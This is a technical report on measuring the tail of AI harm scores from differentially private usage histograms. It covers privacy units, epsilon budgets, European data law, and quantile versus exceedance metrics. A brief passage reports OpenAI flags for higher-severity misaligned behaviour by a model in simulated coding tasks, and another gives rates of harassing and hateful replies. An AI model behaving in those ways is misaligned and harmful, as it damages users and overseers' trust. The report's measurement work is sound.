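# Estimating Tail Quantiles of AI Harm Scores from Differentially Private Usage Histograms

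## The measurement problem and the basics of differential privacy

A company that runs a public chat model needs to know how harmful the model's replies are in ordinary use. The average harm score doesn't help much, because nearly all replies are harmless. The company is mainly concerned with the tail, such as how bad the worst 1% of replies are. If its staff could read every transcript, they could grade the replies, sort the grades and look at the top of the list. But people tell chat models about their illnesses and their employers, and if the company has promised that nobody will read what they write, it has to measure how harmful the worst replies are without reading the transcripts.

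One way to do this is to have software read the replies and release only counts. An automated grader, usually another language model, scores each reply for harm. The company tallies the scores, and before anyone sees the tally, a program adds enough random noise to hide whether any particular person's data was included. Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, is the mathematical standard for how much noise is enough. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it a relatively mature technology that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used successfully.

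Differential privacy is less obviously suited to this task, because the noise is there to hide small numbers of people, and the tail of a harm distribution may consist of just a few people. The questions are how well anyone can estimate the tail from the noisy counts, and how much precision they lose by not having the full transcripts.

### Scores, quantiles and counts

The grader gives each reply a harm score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more harmful replies. A cake recipe might score 0.01, and usable instructions for making a poison might score 0.95. Graders make mistakes, but we assume for now that the scores are right.

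A tail quantile is a score that only a small share of replies exceed. If F(x) is the share of replies that score x or less, the quantile at level p is the smallest x for which F(x) is at least p. The 99th percentile is the quantile at p = 0.99, and at most 1% of replies score above it. *Differentially Private Boxplots* (Ramsay and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2025) uses the same definition of a quantile.

An exceedance rate is the share of replies that score above a fixed threshold. For a threshold of 0.8, it is 1 − F(0.8), where F is the same curve used to find quantiles. To find a quantile, the analyst instead fixes the share and solves for the score. If exactly 1% of replies score above 0.8, then 0.8 is the 99th percentile, give or take gaps in the data. Unlike a quantile, an exceedance rate is one count divided by another, and counts are what differential privacy handles most easily.

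These counts can be very small. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, of 250,000 conversations with its Claude models in a single week, about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's election rules, or about five conversations. The rate also depends on the unit counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports possible signs of a mental health emergency in about 0.07% of users active in a given week but about 0.01% of messages, and adds that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare.

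The estimates start from per-user histograms, which count the replies each user received in each range of harm scores. Someone who received ten replies in a week might have nine in the lowest range and one between 0.80 and 0.85. The histogram leaves out the text of the conversation and the order of the replies. Adding up all users' histograms gives the total for the service.

### Measuring without reading

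Companies already study usage under rules of this kind. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets Anthropic find patterns across millions of conversations without human reviewers reading them. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 used it to run studies for three outside research groups. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample, and the researcher sees only categories and the percentage of conversations in each. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations.

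Anthropic Insights protects users by removing identifying details and dropping small groups. Both precautions are sensible, but neither gives the kind of guarantee that differential privacy does.

Dwork and Roth (2014) point out in the standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, that rich data can identify a person even after names are removed. A postcode, date of birth and sex are often enough, as are three films and the approximate dates on which someone watched them. Researchers identified the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts by matching "anonymized" hospital data with the public voter register. Others identified Netflix subscribers by matching anonymous film ratings with the Internet Movie Database. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) also open their introduction to the field, *Differential Privacy*, with such failures.

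A histogram of harm scores mostly avoids the matching problem because it contains no films or postcodes, but exact counts can still reveal facts about individuals. Dwork and Roth give the example of asking a medical database how many people have the sickle cell trait, and then how many people *not named X* have it. Both answers cover a large group, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether X has the trait. Something similar could happen with harm scores. If a company reports 41 users with a reply above 0.8, and then 40 after one known customer has closed an account and nothing else has changed, anyone who compares the two reports can tell that this customer had a reply above 0.8.

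Subtraction can also reveal small groups that have been hidden. Anthropic Insights omits a category if it has too few conversations or accounts, but Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) concedes that a reader can sometimes work out the missing number. If 100 conversations are 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining one was "high". Anthropic regards this as a possible step towards harm, not a harm in itself. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to re-identify users from the data Anthropic was about to publish, and failed. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that layered precautions of this sort can still leak one user's details, in tests on a local copy of the system with synthetic medical chats.

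A more basic objection to dropping small categories is that the smallest are usually the most harmful. The rule therefore deletes the numbers needed to study the tail, even when publishing them would have endangered nobody.

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) loosely compare Clio's protection to k-anonymity, an older rule under which every released record must look the same as those of at least k − 1 other people. They argue that the exact strength of Clio's protection is hard to state, because it depends on how well a language model follows an instruction to leave out personal details, which may vary from one model to the next. Tamkin and colleagues had themselves written that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to a system that produces rich textual descriptions. Such guarantees are much easier to apply to a histogram of scores, since it is only a list of numbers.

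### The definition

Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and, with some randomness, produces a published result. Call two datasets x and y neighbours if adding or removing one unit of data turns one into the other. In Dwork and Roth's formulation, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ.

When δ is zero, the inequality gives plain ε-differential privacy: no result or set of results can be more than e^ε times as likely with a given unit in the data as without it. The bound also holds in the other direction, because x and y can be swapped. The factor e^ε is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5. Ramsay and Diaz-Rodriguez, like many others, call ε the privacy budget. Smaller values mean stronger privacy and more noise.

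Dwork and Roth explain what this means for a person in the dataset. If the published figures would have a 1% chance of harming her without her data, for example by raising her insurance premium, then at ε = 1 including her data can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%. The bound holds whatever the insurer already knows about her and whatever other data it buys later, so it also limits how much a matching attack like the one on the Netflix data can gain from her presence in the dataset.

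The term δ is a small allowance for results that break the ε bound. It has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people, because a larger δ would permit a procedure that publishes a few people's records in full. The mathematics does not determine what counts as one unit (a message, a conversation or everything from one user) or how small ε should be.

The definition still allows an analyst to learn about people in general. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurer may draw conclusions about her, but it would have drawn the same ones if she had not taken part. Similarly, a harm histogram may show that a model often gives dangerous medical advice, which is the kind of finding about the model that the histogram is meant to produce.

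Differential privacy rules out exact answers, however large the group. Suppose a procedure has no randomness and gives different results for two datasets. If we change one dataset into the other, a row at a time, the result must change at some step. The datasets just before and after that step differ in a single row, so someone who knows all the other rows can use the result to tell which version of that row is in the data. Any guarantee that holds against people with arbitrary outside knowledge therefore needs noise.

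### Noise on one count

The amount of noise a statistic needs depends on its sensitivity, the most that one unit of data can change it. If the unit is one reply, the number of replies that score above 0.8 has a sensitivity of 1, because each reply adds either 0 or 1 to the count.

The standard recipe is the Laplace mechanism. It adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which looks like two exponential curves back to back, with its peak at zero and the density

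(1/2b) · exp(−|x|/b).

The noise scale b equals the sensitivity divided by ε. The variance is 2b², so the standard deviation is about 1.41b. With sensitivity 1, the standard deviation is about 1.4 at ε = 1 and about 14 at ε = 0.1.

This satisfies the definition. Suppose the true count is 5 without a certain reply and 6 with it. The density of publishing a value z is ½·exp(−|z − 5|) in the first case and ½·exp(−|z − 6|) in the second. For any z, the distances to 5 and 6 differ by at most 1, so the ratio of the two densities never exceeds e. A published value of 6.3, for example, is evidence for 6 over 5, but only by a factor of e, about 2.72.

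Large errors are rare. The probability that the noise has magnitude at least tb is exp(−t), so at ε = 1 the published count is off by 3 or more about 5% of the time, and by 7 or more about 0.1% of the time. The noise does not grow with the size of the service. Its standard deviation of 1.4 is more than a quarter of a true count of 5, but negligible relative to a true count of 50,000.

If each unit is one reply, the program can protect a whole histogram by adding independent noise to every bin at the same scale it would use for a single count. This works because the bins do not overlap, so adding or removing a reply changes only one bin's count, by 1. Dwork and Roth give the example of first names in the US census. At ε = 1, one can publish the frequencies of 10,000 names with a 95% chance that none is off by more than about 12. Ten thousand overlapping questions, where one person might change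 every answer, would need noise 10,000 times as large.

The condition about units matters a great deal, though. Desfontaines's PhD thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, gives the example of a log of website visits in which one visitor can account for any number of rows. Noise sized to hide one row doesn't hide a visitor with many rows. In general, a guarantee of ε for one unit weakens to kε for a group of k units. If each message has a guarantee of ε = 1, ten messages from one person together have a guarantee of only ε = 10, for which e^ε is about 22,000. Keeping a histogram for each user addresses this by letting the company measure and limit each person's contribution before adding up the totals.

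*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a similar system that Google uses to study how people use its Recorder app. A language model sorts transcripts into topics inside a secure enclave (hardware that hides its data from the operator), and only a noisy histogram of the topics leaves the enclave, with ε = 1 for each user. The privacy guarantee comes from the counting step, so it holds for any prompt the developers give the model, even one written to single out one person. Replacing the topics with ranges of harm scores would give roughly what a study of harmful replies needs.

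### What happens after the release

Once the noisy counts are published, nothing anyone does with them can weaken the privacy guarantee, provided they don't go back to the raw data. Dwork and Roth call this immunity to post-processing. If someone applies a function f to the published result, f gives an answer in a particular set only when the result falls in the set of values that f maps there, and the privacy inequality already covers every set of results. An analyst can therefore round a count of −0.7 up to zero, add together all the bins above 0.8 or look for the 99th percentile without using any more of the privacy budget.

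Going back to the raw data for another release adds to the privacy loss. The rule for how these losses add up is called composition, and in its simplest form "the epsilons and the deltas add up" (Dwork and Roth). Two releases about the same people at ε = 1 each give a combined guarantee of ε = 2. Some such rule is necessary because if a company published the same count a hundred times with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the results and reduce the standard deviation from 1.4 to 0.14. Composition therefore matters to any company that wants a new figure every week.

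Urania, a system by Liu and colleagues that summarises what people use chatbots for, illustrates both properties. It finds the centres of groups of similar conversations, estimates the size of each group, and then counts keywords within the groups. Each of these three steps draws on the conversations and adds its own noise, and the system's total ε is the sum of their three ε values. A language model then writes the summaries from the noisy keywords alone, which adds nothing to ε.

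### An invented week of traffic

The later calculations use a single example with invented numbers. In one week, one million people use a chat model and receive 19.9 million replies, one for each message.

| | People | Messages each | Replies | Replies scoring above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 990,000 | 10 | 9.9 million | 0.2% |
| Heavy users | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 million | 2% |

The scores range from 0 to 1 and go into 20 bins of width 0.05, so the threshold of 0.8 falls on the boundary between the sixteenth and seventeenth bins. For each person, the company keeps 20 numbers, one per bin, and no text.

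## What privacy rules, promises and attacks require of usage logs

A transcript stripped of names and addresses still reveals a good deal about its writer. Users also dislike having their chats shared, and European law requires companies to use no more personal data than a task needs. These are drawbacks to having the company in the invented week keep such transcripts and let a few analysts read a sample, although that would be simpler than keeping 20 numbers per person. The analysts could check the harm scores against the text, and nobody would have to add noise.

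### What a scrubbed chat history gives away

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, measured how much personal information remains in chat logs after scrubbing. They recruited paid participants in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan through a crowdwork site. The participants consented to share their complete ChatGPT histories and gave their age and country in a survey. Their gender came from the site's records.

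The histories contained 1.24 million user messages. Llama 3.3, an open-weights language model, detected personal information in 34.5% of them, most often about work, education and habits. The median user disclosed personal information within the first 14% of their history.

For the main experiment, the same model flagged every message in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and the researchers removed those messages. They also dropped people with very short histories, which left 1,057 people. The model then predicted each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages. The scores below are weighted F1 values, which combine the share of predictions that are correct with the share of each group's members that the model identifies, and have a maximum of 1.

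| | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The result for country probably overstates how much carefully scrubbed text would reveal. The paper's introduction describes removing the names of people, places and organisations, but according to its methods section, the researchers used that step only to audit disclosures. The model may therefore have received text that still contained place names, and it could identify Brazilians by their Portuguese. The result for gender is harder to attribute to such clues. For age, the model barely outperformed the conventional classifier.

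The model performed poorly on some groups. It mistook 165 of the 360 women for men. It recognised only 53% of the Pakistani users and 75% of the Nigerian ones, and often placed the rest in the United States or Britain. It correctly identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. In 600 sampled explanations, the model treated technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American, and up-to-date interests as a sign of youth. Zaman and Garimella argue that wrong guesses also do harm, since an advertiser or employer may act on them. Their participants were younger, more technical and more fluent in English than their countries' general populations, so the error rates may not apply to other users.

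The study shows that deleting what people say about themselves leaves much of the information in place. What remains is not enough to name anyone, since millions of people are Nigerian women under 25, but the Netflix and hospital cases showed that an outsider can identify people by adding a second dataset.

A histogram of harm scores contains no phrasing, topics or language, so an attacker has little to use in this attack. But each user's histogram is still a record about that person. If a heavy user has 1,000 replies sorted into 20 bins, the 20 counts are probably unique, and anyone who learned them could pick out that user's row. The company has to protect the per-user histograms like any other personal data and release only the noisy totals.

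### What users object to

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, 82% of whom called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents ranked these conversations as more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls. Still, nearly half had asked ChatGPT about their health, and 35% about their finances. They tended to doubt that their chats would stay private, rating their agreement at 40 on average, on a scale where 50 is neutral and 100 is full agreement.

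Each respondent then read 30 short scenarios in which some organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose and the safeguards, and asked how appropriate each use was. Only the safeguards had a detectable effect. Compared with asking for consent in advance, collecting the data without telling people lowered the rating by about 4 points out of 100, while telling them without asking made little difference. Leaving personal details in the text lowered the rating by 2 points, and failing to anonymise the conversations lowered it by 1.4.

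The purpose made no detectable difference, even when it was to study AI's risks to society. Nor did it matter whether the recipient was a hospital, a university researcher or an insurance company. A company that measures harm therefore can't expect users to approve just because its purpose is good. Even with consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal details, the researchers' fitted model gives an average rating of about 41, which is still on the disapproving side of neutral.

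However, every scenario involved sharing the conversations themselves. Tran and colleagues did not ask about sharing a noisy count that nobody could trace back to a conversation. Their survey is good evidence that people dislike having transcripts shared, but only indirect evidence of how they feel about sharing histograms.

### What European law asks

Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, lets a company collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars later uses that conflict with those purposes. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection*, further processing for statistical purposes does not count as a conflict if the company meets the law's conditions for it.

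The most important rule here is data minimisation, under which personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. The Irish regulator explains that a company should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means, and should keep it for as short a time as possible. The European Commission adds that anonymous data is preferable where a company can use it. The Maltese regulator IDPC's *Data Protection Principles* sets out a separate storage rule, which lets a company keep personal data longer for statistical purposes if it takes technical and organisational measures to protect people.

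Under these rules, if noisy histogram counts can estimate the 99th percentile well enough, the company will struggle to justify keeping transcripts for that purpose. If they can't, the company can argue for keeping more than the counts, at least for a small sample and a short time.

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidance on the test for anonymity in July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if nobody could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use.

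A table of totals is not automatically anonymous. The draft points out that aggregate data can relate to individuals if someone has a technique for extracting facts about them. Subtracting this month's 40 users from last month's 41 is one such technique. The chance of identifying any person in the dataset can be above zero, but it must be insignificant in practice. If a few people remain identifiable, the company must treat the whole dataset as personal data unless it handles those people's data separately.

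Under the EDPB's draft, a contract that forbids a recipient to re-identify anyone can supplement technical protection, but it doesn't have the weight of a legal ban. The EDPB also cautions against arguing that nobody would be motivated to try to re-identify people. It advises companies to reassess the risk from time to time, because techniques improve and other data becomes available.

Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The company can link each per-user histogram to an account, so the histograms are personal data for the company, even if the published totals are anonymous to everyone who reads them. If the company is likely to pass data to someone who can identify people in it, the EDPB regards the data as personal for the company too. The Commission has proposed a narrower rule that would drop this point, and the regulators object that it would shrink the law's reach,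 as the National Law Review reports. The dispute matters less for a table on a public website, because anyone may read it.

Differential privacy suits this test quite well because it protects against subtraction and matching and gives every unit of data the same guarantee. But it doesn't settle the legal question, which is how likely someone is to identify a person. That likelihood depends partly on what information outsiders already have, and no formula derives it from ε.

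### Deletion promises and a court order

Contracts can be stricter than the law. Some business customers buy a "zero retention" service, under which the developer does not store prompts or replies after answering. The developer could include these customers in a harm histogram only if it scored each reply as the model produced it and the contract allowed it to keep the score. If the developer leaves them out, the histogram covers only customers on ordinary terms, whose use may be quite different.

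A court can override a company's promise to delete logs. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September. A company that had stored only noisy totals would have had no conversations to hand over.

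### The duty to know about harm

Other laws push companies to find out more about what their models do. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to report serious incidents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also track and report such incidents. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

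None of these laws requires a percentile of harm scores, a tail average or even the share of harmful replies. The incident rules concern single events, which somebody has to find and describe, and a histogram isn't enough for that. The AI Act's monitoring duty comes closer, but it largely leaves the choice of statistics to the provider and doesn't cover every chat model. Publishing a 99th percentile is therefore voluntary, and a company can't cite a legal requirement for it as a reason to keep transcripts.

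### Choosing the unit

To turn these requirements into a specification, the company must decide what unit the guarantee protects, how small ε should be, how long a period each guarantee covers, and whom users have to trust with the raw data.

NIST has published advice on judging such choices, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The agency says it did so partly because a software vendor may promise that nobody will ever be able to re-identify a person in the data, and buyers have lacked a standard for judging that claim. In the public draft, Near and Darais (2023) describe an ε of 1 or less as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown that values towards the top of that range don't always protect people meaningfully.

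They consider the unit of privacy more important than ε in many respects because, as Desfontaines explained for website logs, noise that hides one row doesn't hide a visitor who has many rows.

Suppose the company protects single chat messages at ε = 1, and one heavy user received 20 replies scoring above 0.8, the average for heavy users in the invented week. Someone who knows the count for everyone else can subtract it from the published total. The result is 20 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.4, which is far enough from zero to reveal that the user received such replies.

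A conversation is a more natural unit to protect than a message, since users often spread a request over several messages, as Tannenbaum (2026) found in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*. Google has used conversations as the unit in some systems and users in others. But protecting each conversation leaves heavy users about as exposed as protecting each message would.

### A hundred conversations at ε = 0.04

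Suppose every conversation in the invented week has ten messages, so a light user has one conversation and a heavy user has 100. The company promises ε = 0.04 per conversation, which looks very strict because e^0.04 is only about 1.04.

Let x₀ be the full dataset, and let x₁, x₂ and so on up to x₁₀₀ be the dataset after removing one, two and finally all 100 of a heavy user's conversations. Each step removes a single conversation, so the definition of differential privacy applies to every step:

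Pr[M(x₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^0.04 · Pr[M(x₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^0.08 · Pr[M(x₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^4 · Pr[M(x₁₀₀) ∈ S].

For this user as a whole, the guarantee is therefore only ε = 100 × 0.04 = 4, and e^4 is about 55. This is the group privacy rule from the previous section, with one person's conversations as the group. If the guarantee also has a δ, the same chain multiplies that δ by 1 + e^0.04 + … + e^3.96, or about 1,300.

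Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain person used the service that week. The table gives the total ε for each kind of user under three promises and, in brackets, the highest probability the published histogram could raise that 50% to.

| The company's promise | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.04 per message | 0.4 (60%) | 40 (almost 100%) |
| ε = 0.04 per conversation | 0.04 (51%) | 4 (98%) |
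| ε = 1 per user | 1 (73%) | 1 (73%) |

A promise of ε = 1 per user is 25 times weaker than ε = 0.04 per conversation for light users, but it protects heavy users considerably better.

These are upper limits, and a heavy user's actual exposure depends on what the outsider wants to know. Suppose each conversation counts once in the histogram, in the bin of its highest harm score. Removing all 100 conversations changes the bins by 100 in total, so the factor of 55 can occur. The factor is much smaller if the outsider wants to know only whether two of the conversations were harmful. Moving a conversation to another bin takes one removal and one addition, so moving two takes four steps, which gives a total ε of 0.16 and a factor of about 1.17. For someone with 50 harmful conversations, the total ε is again 4. The conversation-level promise is therefore weakest for people with many harmful conversations,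 whom a tail measure is most likely to pick up.

As a compromise, one 2020 data release added noise designed to protect single actions, but enough of it to give 99% of users a stated guarantee for all their actions together. The most active 1% got less protection. In *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Desfontaines calls this approach worth considering but warns that adding inactive accounts would push more of the active users into the 1% without that guarantee. In the invented week, heavy users are exactly 1% of the people and receive half of the replies, so the compromise could leave all of them without it. The approach is also hard to reconcile with the EDPB's view that anonymisation has to work for everyone in the dataset.

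Near and Darais recommend protecting whole users by default. This requires more noise, enough to hide all 1,000 of a heavy user's replies unless the company limits how many it counts from each user.

### Choosing the period and whom to trust

Even a guarantee for whole users may cover only a day or a week. Apple learns new words for its keyboard suggestions with ε = 16 per user per day, according to a list of deployments on the blog *Ted is writing things*. Near and Darais explain that a daily limit on contributions protects what someone did on one day, but not what they do every day. For harm scores, a weekly guarantee would protect a person who had one bad night better than a person who asks about suicide every week, because the privacy losses from successive weeks add up.

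Differential privacy also does not protect the raw data. Near and Darais note that the guarantee offers no protection if somebody steals the transcripts or the per-user scores. The EDPB's list of people who might try to identify someone includes rogue employees, criminals and intelligence agencies. A specification therefore has to state which program may read the replies, who can change that program, and when the company erases each user's scores. It should also cover other figures published from the same data. If a safety report gives the exact number of users with a reply scoring above 0.8, adding noise to the histogram does not hide that number.

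For the invented week, a reasonable specification would be ε = 1 and δ = 0, covering everything one user received during the week. The company would score replies automatically, keep no extra copy of the text for the measurement, erase the per-user histograms after adding them up, and publish no exact counts from the same data. Users would have to trust that the company had done these things, unless a secure enclave or an outside auditor could confirm it.

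## Choosing which tail to measure

A percentile is a position in a ranked list, and "the 99th percentile of harm" could refer to a list of replies, conversations or people. In the invented week, each choice gives a different answer, even though the threshold and the scores are the same.

### Replies, people and the average person

Light users received 19,800 replies that scored above 0.8 (0.2% of their total), and heavy users received 200,000 (2% of theirs). Together that is 219,800 of 19.9 million replies, so a reply drawn at random from the week's output has a 1.10% chance of scoring above 0.8. This rate is useful for questions about the model's output as a whole, such as how many replies a filter would have to block.

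To count people instead, we need to know how the harmful replies are spread among them. If we assume that replies are independent, so one harmful reply doesn't make another more likely, a light user has a 0.998^10, or about 98.02%, chance of receiving ten replies with none harmful. The other 1.98% of light users, about 19,600 people, receive at least one harmful reply. A heavy user's chance of receiving none is 0.98^1000, about two in a billion, so all 10,000 heavy users receive at least one. In total, harmful replies reach about 29,600 of the million users, or 2.96%.

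The company could also calculate each user's share of harmful replies and average those shares, so that every user counts equally. The result is 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 2%, or 0.22%. This is the chance that a reply is harmful if we pick a user at random and then pick one of that user's replies at random.

| What the company measures | Share above 0.8 | Heavy users' part of it | Percentile at which 0.8 falls |
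|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1.10% | 91% | 98.9th |
| People, by their worst reply | 2.96% | 34% | 97.0th |
| Replies, with every person weighted equally | 0.22% | 9% | 99.8th |

The 99th percentile is therefore a little above 0.8 for replies, higher for people's worst replies, and no higher than 0.8 when every person has equal weight.

A change in the model can also lower one of the three figures sharply while barely affecting the others. Suppose an update halves the heavy users' rate from 2% to 1%. The share of replies above 0.8 falls from 1.10% to 0.60%. The share of people who receive at least one such reply stays at 2.96%, because a heavy user with 1,000 replies is still almost certain to get one. The equally weighted share falls only from 0.22% to 0.21%.

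Independence is probably the weakest assumption here, since someone who asks for one dangerous thing may well ask for more. In the most concentrated case, everyone who received a harmful reply would have received only harmful replies. The 19,800 harmful replies to light users would then reach only 1,980 people, and the 200,000 to heavy users only 200, which together make up 0.22% of all users. This equals the equally weighted average of users' harmful shares, which is always a lower limit on the proportion of people affected because nobody's own share can exceed 100%. If the harmful replies instead reach as many different people as possible, the proportion is 2.98%, so the same total of 219,800 harmful replies could affect anywhere from 0.22% to 2.98% of users.

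The share of users who receive at least one reply scoring above 0.8 also depends on the length of the period. If the same million users behaved the same way for four weeks, and replies were independent, that share would be about 8.6%. The share of replies scoring above 0.8 would still be 1.10%.

Conversations are another possible unit. With ten messages in each, about 10.2% of the week's conversations would contain a reply above 0.8, which is more than the share of people because heavy users have half of the conversations. The gap between the message and conversation rates can be much smaller in real data. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that at least one of its detectors for abusive messages flagged 4.96% of users' messages and 6.82% of conversations. If flagged messages had been scattered at random, even two-message conversations would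 have had a rate of nearly 10%, so either most conversations were very short or the flagged messages were clustered.

### What OpenAI's two rates imply

In October 2025, OpenAI reported possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. It also found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. Each pair of rates uses the same description for users and messages, so the ratio between them is somewhat informative.

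If OpenAI counts a user whenever it flags one of that user's messages, then

share of messages = share of users × (flagged messages per flagged user ÷ messages per average user).

For psychosis and mania, the fraction in brackets is about one seventh. If the average user sent 70 messages in a week, a person with signs of either would have sent about ten messages that showed them. But OpenAI rounded its figures, so 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, and the fraction could be anywhere from about a fifteenth to a quarter. The one fifth for emotional attachment is well within that range.

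The same calculation would be wrong for OpenAI's suicide figures because they differ in definition as well as unit. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

Converting between users and conversations is guesswork without the underlying data. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) scales up a weekly rate of 0.15% of users to estimate how many conversations of one kind occur each month in the United States. It acknowledges that one user may have several such conversations, and that the method may count a conversation more than once if it lasts longer than a week. It also assumes that people use other chatbots the way they use ChatGPT.

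OpenAI does not appear to have updated the October rates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million but gives no new prevalence. If the 0.07% rate still held, it would mean about 630,000 people a week. The newer numbers in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) measure the share of replies that break the company's rules on mental health. OpenAI forecast in July 2026 that this share would fall from 0.03% with GPT-5.5 to 0.02% with GPT-5.6 Sol. It isn't comparable with the October rates, because those describe the state users appear to be in, and a user in crisis may receive a good reply.

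### Quantile, exceedance rate or tail average

Once the company has chosen a unit, it still has to summarise the tail. Besides a quantile or an exceedance rate, it can use a tail average, also called conditional value-at-risk or CVaR, which is the mean score among the worst share τ of cases. If Q(p) is the quantile at level p, the tail average is

(1/τ) × ∫ Q(p) dp, with p running from 1 − τ to 1.

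Expected shortfall at the 99th percentile averages all the quantiles from the 99th upwards, so unlike the 99th percentile itself, it depends on how bad the cases beyond that point are.

To see how the three behave, suppose that the 1.10% of replies above 0.8 consists of 0.50% between 0.80 and 0.85, 0.30% between 0.85 and 0.90, 0.20% between 0.90 and 0.95, and 0.10% above 0.95. Suppose also that scores are spread evenly within each bin. The worst 1% is then the 0.60% of replies above 0.85 plus the top four fifths of the bin below, so the 99th percentile is 0.81.

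Next week, the share of replies scoring above 0.95 doubles to 0.20%. The extra replies may be to questions that the model used to handle harmlessly, or to questions whose answers used to score between 0.90 and 0.95.

| | Before | Extra replies were harmless before | Extra replies scored 0.90–0.95 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share above 0.95 | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Share above 0.8 | 1.10% | 1.20% | 1.10% |
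| 99th percentile | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Average of the worst 1% | 0.877 | 0.893 | 0.882 |

In this example, the most serious harm doubles, but the 99th percentile moves little or not at all. If the extra replies were already in the worst 1%, the percentile stays the same because it depends only on how many replies lie above it. If they were harmless before, it rises by only 0.01, which is well within one bin.

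The tail average (CVaR) responds only slightly to the change. CVaR is popular in finance, where a loss can be a thousand times larger than the 99th percentile loss. Harm scores stop at 1, so even the most dangerous reply can't raise the average much. The exceedance rate at 0.95 is the only measure in the table that doubles when the harm doubles.

An exceedance rate counts a reply just over the threshold the same as one at the top of the scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, Sol. This is useful for comparing the models above a fixed level of severity, but the result would be the same whether Astra's remaining flags were borderline or extreme.

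The summaries also require different properties of the score. A quantile requires only that the scores rank replies correctly. Squaring every score, for example, would leave the same reply at the 99th percentile. An exceedance rate also requires a meaningful threshold. A tail average requires both correct ranking and meaningful distances between scores, so that going from 0.8 to 0.9 is the same increase in harm as going from 0.9 to 1. Few graders produce scores that meet this requirement, and grader mistakes make all three measures less accurate.

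### Harms that the 99th percentile misses

Serious harm from deployed chat models mostly occurs at rates below 1%. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often OpenAI's models broke various rules in ChatGPT traffic between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and an automated grader labelled the final reply in each conversation.

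| Kind of disallowed reply | Models compared | Before, per 100,000 replies | After, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | 32.0 | 70.4 |
| Hate | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 32.1 |

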